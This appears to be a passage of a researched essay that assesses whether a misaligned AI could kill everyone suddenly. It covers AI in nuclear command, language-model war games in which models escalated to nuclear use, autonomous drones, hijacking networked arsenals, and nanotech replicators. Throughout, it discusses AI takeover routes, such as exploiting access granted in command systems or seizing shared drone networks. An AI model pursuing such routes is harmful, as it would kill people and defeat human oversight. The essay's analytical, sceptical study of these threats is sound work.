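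According to these accounts, Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. The nickname "Dead Hand" therefore suggests more automation than the best evidence supports.

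The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation. Nobody outside Russia reliably knows how it has changed since, and there is no good public evidence that Russia has removed the officers or added AI. ChinaTalk's guests discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. One likely reason is that the United States keeps more submarines hidden at sea, so it depends less on a fast response.

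People disagree about how much these systems already use AI. Kristensen and Korda assume that it is used mainly in support functions such as maintenance and training, not in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. But in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces described AI as "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps to interpret vast amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes this statement as a sign of danger. The accounts may be compatible, since his command has many tasks besides deciding whether to launch.

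AI could make a false alarm less likely. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, an arms manufacturer, was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also detect a faulty sensor. But identifying a launch is easier than understanding why it happened, and an AI may lack the political context. Agahi warns against acting on unverified AI assessments, citing the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. The US military was using AI to help identify targets in that war.

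A human who approves the final order may have little control if AI has shaped everything they know about the situation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether human control means anything when events move so fast that leaders depend on AI assessments. A misaligned AI in this position would not have to break in, because the state would already have given it access and leaders would have reason to believe it.

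The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* identifies a related danger in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI increasingly helps predict launches. Radar can be used to check an AI's report that missiles are already in flight, but not its prediction that an enemy will attack tomorrow. A state that believes a false prediction may strike first.

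### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement is a political statement with no means of verification, and it doesn't cover the warnings and advice that lead to the decision.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader commitment earlier, in a July 2022 working paper that promised human control over actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out (cited in Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*). Russia has joined neither commitment.

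American law also supports human control, but only weakly. The annual defence act for 2025 includes a provision that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Congress titled the provision a "sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, and such provisions usually express an opinion without creating an enforceable duty.

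Congress has considered going further. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on military AI rules. A separate U.S. Senate bill (2026) would class any use of AI in nuclear command and control as "high-consequence". In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put safeguards into the next defence act.

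The wider diplomatic situation has worsened. The UN General Assembly has adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, describes human control as a broad political principle that governments still have to turn into working safeguards.

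### What language models do in war games

Researchers cannot test an AI in a real nuclear crisis, so some have tested language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of eight fictional countries. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and in each simulation copies of one model ran all eight countries. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

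All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now very old. Rivera and colleagues also warned that the wording of the models' instructions probably affected the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple changes in how people used the models greatly reduced escalation in a similar game, which supports that warning.

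*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a fictional nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself, in a set of 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

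In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. In 76 per cent, a player at least threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

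GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. This is worrying because a missile warning also imposes a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

The games encouraged aggression in several ways. Some leaders were given a taste for risk, some players were told that an opportunity might not come again, and a winner was declared even after a nuclear exchange. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His study had no human players for comparison, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues. According to Payne's summary, that experiment found models significantly more aggressive than national-security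 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

These results are a good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a crisis, especially as the same model behaved so differently under a deadline. They are weak evidence about a misaligned AI, because playing a ruthless president at a researcher's request doesn't reveal a model's own goals, and the games did not test whether the model could get hold of a weapon or deceive a real government.

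### How quickly would people die?

| Stage | Time | Main cause of death |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and decision | Minutes | None |
| Missile flight | About 10 to 15 minutes from a nearby submarine; about 30 between continents | None |
| Explosion | Seconds to minutes at each target | Heat, blast and radiation |
| Fires | Hours to days | Burns, smoke and collapsing buildings |
| Fallout | Days to weeks | Radiation sickness |
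| Famine | Months to years | Hunger and disease |

People close to a nuclear explosion would die within seconds, but cities would be hit at different times. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO that began with a few tactical nuclear weapons and grew into attacks on cities. They estimated that the war would kill or injure more than 90 million people within the first few hours, or about one person in 90 worldwide. Many of the injured would survive for at least a while.

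Fallout is radioactive dust that settles downwind of an explosion. Its radiation falls roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so a level of 100 units one hour after an explosion drops to about 10 after seven hours and 1 after two days. People who stay in a basement for those two days therefore avoid most of the danger. People who receive a lethal dose usually die days or weeks later.

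### How many would starve?

In the worst estimates, most deaths come from hunger. Burning cities would produce soot, and some of it might rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. There it would block sunlight around the world for years. Scientists call the resulting cold and darkness nuclear winter.

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modeled how several amounts of soot would affect the climate and used the results to estimate harvests and fish catches. They assumed international food trade would stop.

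| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger warheads | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In CNA, Toby Walsh says that current arsenals could perhaps kill half of humanity, mainly through famine, an estimate that falls between the last two rows. The worst case uses 4,400 warheads, slightly more than all nine nuclear powers had deployed in January 2026 and about twice the number on high alert. A war that began with a false warning would probably start with the warheads on high alert, though both countries could load more from storage if they survived long enough.

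The main dispute is about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a lasting winter. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who also worked on the 2022 famine study, objected with his colleagues that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that the effect depends heavily on the amount of fuel, so fires in dense cities could cause serious cooling, while fires in lightly built areas might cause very little.

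Evidence from real fires partly supports each side. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 did not reach the stratosphere in large amounts, contrary to some predictions. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach it, and rose even higher as sunlight warmed it. Neither case closely resembles hundreds of cities burning at once.

Newer work has not settled the matter. In 2025 the US National Academies found large uncertainties at almost every stage, from the choice of targets to the effect on food. The same year, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that the world's maize harvest would fall by about 7 per cent in the smallest of these soot scenarios and 80 per cent in the largest. They also found that planting faster-growing varieties could recover some of the loss. These studies examine what a given amount of soot would do to crops, but do not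 establish how much soot a war would produce.

Nuclear war comes closer to the popular claim than attacks on power grids or cars. The first strikes could kill tens of millions of people in under an hour, with no public warning. But an AI still could not kill everyone in seconds, because missiles take time to arrive and most people do not live near a target.

A nuclear war would also not kill everyone. Even if the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths is right, a billion or more people would survive, and Xia and colleagues found that Australia and New Zealand would fare much better than most countries. The famine would take months to develop, giving survivors time to ration grain, slaughter livestock they could no longer feed and plant hardier crops. Many people would therefore be able to respond, and Yudkowsky's superintelligence would kill everyone at once to prevent such a response.

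## Could an AI use drones and robots to kill on a large scale?

An armed drone can follow one person down a street, so drones could kill people who live far from any likely nuclear target. A few models already seem to select targets without a human operator. But to kill everyone this way, an AI would need billions of drones within a short flight of nearly every home on Earth. Ukraine, one of the largest makers of military drones, produces a few million a year.

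### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. US military policy uses almost the same definition, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Stuart Russell (2022) compares such a weapon to a chess program. Programmers write the program but do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its target based on what its camera shows, which its operator could not know at launch, and this requires no consciousness or malice.

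Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had defences that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew might react too slowly. Weapons that hunt people automatically are newer. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones pursuing retreating fighters in Libya, but its wording leaves unclear whether the drones chose their own targets.

### The drones of the war in Ukraine

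Most drones at the front in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and crashes into a target. CSIS estimates that drones of all kinds carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A typical hit still takes three to six people, with a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the strike. Most drones also depend on a continuous radio link, which jamming or a hill can cut.

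Ukraine and Russia are adding autonomy to their drones mainly to get around jamming. In the most common version, the pilot picks a target and software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that of nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had such guidance. CSIS now describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine. A Ukrainian drone programmer, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy".

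Russia's V2U drone probably goes further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. In combat, V2Us have selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties. But CSIS concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can plan a whole mission from a goal by itself.

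An FPV drone's battery usually lasts less than half an hour. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in January that drones had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, which he wanted to extend to 100, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Millions of drones for the front line* (2026). Ukraine also has long-range drones that can fly more than 2,000 kilometres, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). These are small aeroplanes that cost far more than FPV drones and take many hours to fly that far.

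Ukraine's drone production has roughly doubled every year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts it at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least four million in 2025. Wall (2026), in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, reports that the defence ministry has confirmed the 2025 figure and plans more than seven million for 2026. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports that President Zelensky has claimed Ukraine has the capacity to make ten million a year. Capacity is what factories could build with enough money and parts, so actual output may be well below that. The United States makes only about 100,000 drones a year.

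### The Slaughterbots argument

Killing a million people with rifles takes an army of soldiers who must be fed, trained and willing to obey. Russell argues that autonomous weapons would remove the need for an army. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, one person could launch a million at once, and the number of deaths would depend on the number of weapons rather than soldiers.

He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He calls such weapons "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". A swarm could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

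The devices would not have to be very reliable. A self-driving car must almost never make a mistake, but Russell says that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three instead of one. If their failures were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 99.2 per cent of the time. But a wall or a net that stopped the first device would probably stop the other two.

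Russell made this argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015 and then helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film that millions of people have watched. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny killer quadcopter, and unknown attackers use swarms of them against the US Congress and university students. When Russell showed the film at a UN meeting in 2017, the Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Paul Scharre had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an article on the website of his think tank, CNAS (2017), he criticized the film's "leaps of logic" and called it "very much science fiction".

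Russell has been right about autonomy, which arrived much sooner than the ambassador expected, but not yet about size. The World Economic Forum (2022) said that a fully autonomous quadcopter still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and battery, though special-purpose chips could reduce that to a few centimetres. The V2U is also far bigger than a tin of shoe polish, and no army is known to have mass-produced anything like the device in the film.

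The change Russell fears would help a misaligned AI, which would no longer need an army of people willing to commit a massacre. He also warns that hackers could turn autonomous weapons against their owners once a war has started.

### War faster than people can follow

Scharre worries more about speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he argues that competition will push armies to let machines make decisions even if commanders would rather not. If one side's machines decide faster, the other side may have to match them, even if the faster decisions are worse. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) reports that some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions.

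Scharre's main comparison is with share trading. Algorithms trade in milliseconds, and occasionally they react to one another so quickly that prices collapse before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing weapons escalate in the same way and nobody has the authority to stop them.

Autonomy also makes larger attacks possible. Scharre points out that 10,000 remotely piloted drones need about 10,000 pilots, while one person could send out a swarm of 100 autonomous drones. Pilots take time to train, but copying software costs almost nothing. He still expects the full change to take several decades, mainly because armies are slow to adopt new ways of fighting. He gives the example of US Air Force drone pilots, who wear flight suits and sit in a cockpit on the ground.

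The Pentagon now seems to be in more of a hurry than that. In April 2026 it revised its guidance on choosing targets, which now states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also reports a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always involved in critical decisions. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon has also asked for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, up from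 an initial $225 million.

A flash war would mostly kill soldiers and people near military targets, unless it led to a nuclear exchange. It is relevant to a deliberate attack by an AI mainly because armies competing for speed would give the AI control that it would otherwise have to steal.

Scharre also suggests that AI could make surprise harder. Satellites let the United States watch Russia's army gather before the 2022 invasion, and drones over Ukraine now make it very difficult to assemble troops for an assault without being seen. The same surveillance would make it harder for an AI to build and move an enormous fleet of drones in secret.

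### One drone for each person

At Ukraine's 2025 rate of four million drones a year, making one for each of the world's eight billion people would take 2,000 years. Faster production would shorten this considerably, as would drones that could each kill more than one person.

| Drones made each year | Time to arm against eight billion people, one death per drone | Time with ten deaths per drone |
|---|---|---|
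| 4 million | 2,000 years | 200 years |
| 40 million | 200 years | 20 years |
| 400 million | 20 years | 2 years |
| 4 billion | 2 years | About 10 weeks |

If Ukraine's drone output kept doubling every year, the total built since the start of 2025 would pass eight billion in 2035. Making that many small electronic devices is physically possible, since manufacturers already sell more than a billion smartphones a year. But the drones would need motors, batteries and explosives as well as chips, and an AI would have to explain to many suppliers what the parts were for.

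An attacker would be very optimistic to expect an average of ten deaths per drone. A large explosive can kill ten people in a crowd, but the survivors would scatter, and later drones would have to find people one or two at a time.

Experience in Ukraine suggests that one death per drone is too high an estimate. Ukraine's forces were due to receive three million FPV drones by the end of 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Ukraine claims to have killed or wounded more than 400,000 Russian soldiers that year, and its National Security and Defense Council attributes over 60 per cent of enemy losses to FPV drones. If that share applies to soldiers, FPV drones killed or wounded about 250,000 of them, or one for every 12 drones. At that rate, killing or wounding everyone in the world would take almost 100 billion drones.

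That estimate is rough. A surprise attack on civilians might be far more efficient, because many of Ukraine's drones are aimed at vehicles or lost to jamming, and soldiers know how to hide. But defenders improve quickly. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 to shoot down attacking drones, and claims that they succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. Russia launched about 5,300 long-range drones in October 2025 alone, yet UN monitors counted roughly 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine from all weapons during the entire year. Russia often aimed at power stations rather than people, so a campaign designed to kill civilians would have been deadlier.

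### Storage, charging and distance

Russell suggests that a shipping container could hold a million of his tiny quadcopters. A forty-foot container carries about 27 tonnes in 67 cubic metres, so each device could weigh at most 27 grams and would have to fit into a cube about four centimetres wide, which is just about plausible. Eight billion of them would fill 8,000 containers, and one of the world's largest container ships could carry that many.

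Distributing them would be much harder. The Crazyflie, a research quadcopter, weighs 27 grams and flies for about seven minutes without any explosive. At ten metres a second in still air, it would travel about four kilometres, so drones from one release point could cover around 50 square kilometres. The world's land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so an AI would need some 2.7 million release points to reach all of it. Far fewer would be enough for the big cities, but billions of people live elsewhere.

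The drones would also have to be ready to launch when the attack began. Batteries lose charge in storage, so each container would need a power supply connected to every drone, leaving less room for drones. It would also need a way to release a million drones without collisions. If even a few containers opened early, or a customs officer looked inside one, people everywhere would start searching for the rest.

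Larger drones avoid some of these problems because they can fly further, but they are easier to detect and take longer to arrive in large numbers. A long-range drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes about 11 hours to cover 2,000 kilometres. The first victims of an attack might die within seconds of being found, but people in cellars, ships and remote villages would have hours or days to respond. People indoors would also have some protection from very small drones, since a 27-gram quadcopter cannot open a closed door.

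### Could one intruder command many arsenals?

An AI that hijacked existing drones would not need to build its own. But if it seized all four million that Ukraine made in 2025 and killed one person with each, about 0.05 per cent of humanity would die. Many of those drones no longer exist, because Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month.

Stored weapons are also hard to hijack. A drone in a crate with its battery disconnected cannot receive an order, and someone usually has to attach the explosive before launch. The variety of drones and control systems makes it harder to hijack many at once. Ukraine alone uses about 400 types of drone. In the United States, manufacturers supply their own control software, and the army, navy and air force are each building their own systems to connect the drones. Autonomy can also make a drone harder to take over. If a V2U has no radio, an intruder would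 have to alter its software before launch.

Armies are working to remove some of these barriers because incompatible weapons make fighting harder. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that it joins every drone, sensor and weapon into "just one single network". In May 2026 the US Army held Operation Jailbreak, an event to make American systems exchange data, and CSIS recommends a common software layer for drones from every manufacturer and service. An intruder in such a system might send false targets to thousands of units at once. As long as people still fly most of the drones, some pilots would notice that they were attacking their own side or a school, but fully autonomous drones would continue the attack.

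Enemies also depend on the same suppliers. Bondar reports that American companies made more than half of 705 AI-related components identified in Russian drones, including 57 per cent of the processors. Russian developers adapt openly available AI models from American, European and Chinese companies. A flaw in a common chip or model could therefore appear in weapons on both sides of a war. Such a flaw would be much less useful to an AI than a shared control system, because the AI would still need a way to exploit it in each design and tell the drones whom to attack.

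Having many separate arsenals therefore does offer protection, but that protection is likely to shrink. The Pentagon says it is building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to help commanders manage battles. As with AI advisers in nuclear command, misaligned agents that had authority over weapons would not have to break into the systems that control them.

### Humanoid and factory robots

Robots are an even less likely means of killing everyone. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, but most are arms bolted to the floor, often behind a safety barrier. Humanoid robots can walk, but the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 in 2025. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed a flaw in humanoid and four-legged robots from the Chinese company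 Unitree. It let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Even if every humanoid robot shipped in 2025 had this flaw, they would be too few, too slow and too short of battery power to threaten a large population. Robots might be more useful to an AI as workers after it had defeated humanity by other means.

### Rules on human judgement

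The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

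On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS wants the new version to treat software that selects targets and commands drones as a weapon in its own right. That would be sensible if the main danger is an AI commanding many drones, since testing each drone separately might not reveal a fault in the software that directs them.

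The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over a Pentagon policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented. A company's contract terms are a weak safeguard because a government can put pressure on the company or buy from a competitor.

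International rules are weaker still, and no treaty specifically banning autonomous weapons is in force. Countries have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, but the talks require consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Russell says the United States and Russia both opposed a binding treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for one by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks. The Geneva group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

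In 2019, Russell and a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for them, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Countries could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks but not swarms of tiny drones. Russell thinks a total ban would be better, partly because manufacturers would keep pushing against a size limit. A misaligned AI would not obey either rule, but if governments did, no factories would already be making the only kind of drone small and cheap enough to build by the billion.

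## Could engineered germs or self-replicating machines kill everyone at the same moment?

Serious versions of the claim that everyone could die at once depend on self-replicating machines or engineered germs. Somebody has to build every car, missile or drone, and each one has to travel to its victims. A weapon that copies itself avoids both problems. It could start as a single specimen, spread around the world over weeks or months, and do no harm until it was inside nearly everyone. If all the copies then acted together, people could die within seconds.

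The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that killing everyone suddenly practically requires nanotechnology, by which it means microscopic robots that build things atom by atom. This is because people would notice an AI building ordinary robots and attack before it finished. The essay allows two possible exceptions: programmable living organisms, which it considers a form of nanotechnology anyway, and a world in which every household already owns a robot that an AI could use as a weapon. That world is a long way off, given how few humanoid robots exist.

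### Drexler's molecular factories

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made self-replicating machines famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", devices that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in position to bond. He hoped they would bring manufacturing without pollution and something close to immortality, but he warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth.

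The danger comes from exponential growth. If one machine copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than eight trillion machines after 43 days, or about a thousand for each person alive.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a more controlled system, a desktop factory based on mechanosynthesis, in which a machine pushes molecules together at a chosen point. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. The factory would use tiny arms and conveyors to position molecules, join small parts into larger ones, and eventually make another factory. By 2003 Drexler was stressing that such factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

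People can supply a desktop factory with power and raw materials, but a machine meant to kill everyone would have to find both in the open air, survive the weather and copy itself without supervision. That is a much harder design problem, so free-living replicators might not be possible even if Drexler's factories are.

### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article, he argued that an assembler would need to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

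The argument that followed appears in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes do in living cells, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to one another.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. The known ones work in water, and life's chemistry cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Nobody had discovered a chemistry that was as precise as an enzyme's but worked without water. Drexler answered that mechanical control would replace the liquid. He expected a machine using well-chosen molecules to carry out around a million reactions a second with very few errors. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would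 make "a very, very short list".

The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. This is fair if the question is whether a law of physics forbids his machines, because Smalley did not identify one. But Drexler had no working example. Only experiments could show how many reactions were reliable, and hardly any experiments had been done by 2003.

### "Diamondoid bacteria"

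In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes machines he calls "diamondoid bacteria", which would hide in people's blood and all strike within the same second. Diamondoids are molecules whose carbon atoms form rigid cages, as they do in diamond. The machines would run on sunlight and build themselves from elements in the air. A timer would let them act together without a signal that somebody might intercept or block.

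Weak bonds hold many parts of a living cell in shape, so a machine made of a stiffer material such as diamond might overpower cells and survive the body's defences. But stiffness would not help the machine get the materials and energy it needs to copy itself. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay named after the popular term for runaway replicators, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that needed a rare element would face the same limit. Yudkowsky's machines avoid this by using common elements, but carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent of the air, and very little sunlight would reach a machine in the bloodstream.

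### What laboratories had shown by 2023

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examined how close anyone had come to building such things. Titotal, who writes under a pseudonym, is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, though he says he is not an expert on every topic he covers. He found that "diamondoid bacteria" was not a scientific term. Yudkowsky seems to have coined it in a Twitter post in September 2021.

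In the early 2000s, however, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, started a research collaboration to develop a nanofactory that would build with diamond. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel and then build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish everything except the factory by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

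Almost all of their published work was theoretical. In one study, they simulated tools meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave it there. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to both your hand and the wall, then ripping your hand away, which may take the brick with it. The best tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. A later simulation study reported that it succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising. The first study also found that two tools could fuse if they touched, which would be a serious problem in a factory containing billions of them.

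Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months working on diamond, the team had a few blurred images of the surface and had not placed any atoms. It switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and had more success. Moriarty told titotal that science was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had used such instruments to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

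titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. He also noted that supporters had a poor record of prediction. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Mechanosynthesis has advanced since then. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose papers Freitas and Merkle have co-written, uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that images individual atoms. The company scatters tall molecules over one silicon surface and moves a second, flat piece of silicon over them. Each molecule acts as a tool that can add or remove a few atoms. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method.

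In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. They drew an X with nine pairs and added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms. A single placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Each step of a four-step pattern succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time, which gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four.

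In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) also described removing atoms. Their original tool was unpredictable, so they could rarely aim for a particular structure that took more than about five steps. After they redesigned it, partly by replacing a germanium atom with carbon, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

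These papers weaken two sceptical claims. Research on mechanosynthesis is still active, although titotal described the work on diamond as "fairly dead" in 2023. Pushing molecules together can also produce the intended reaction, rather than always the wrong one, though only a few reactions have been shown to work. This research is still very far from producing a self-replicating machine.

| Step | Publicly shown by 2026? |
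|---|---|
| Place carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon | Yes, in a vacuum at about −269 °C |
| Do the same on diamond | No |
| Build a moving part this way | No |
| Build a factory that copies itself | No |
| Copy itself outdoors using sunlight and air | No |
| Spread unnoticed, enter people's bodies and act on a timer | No |

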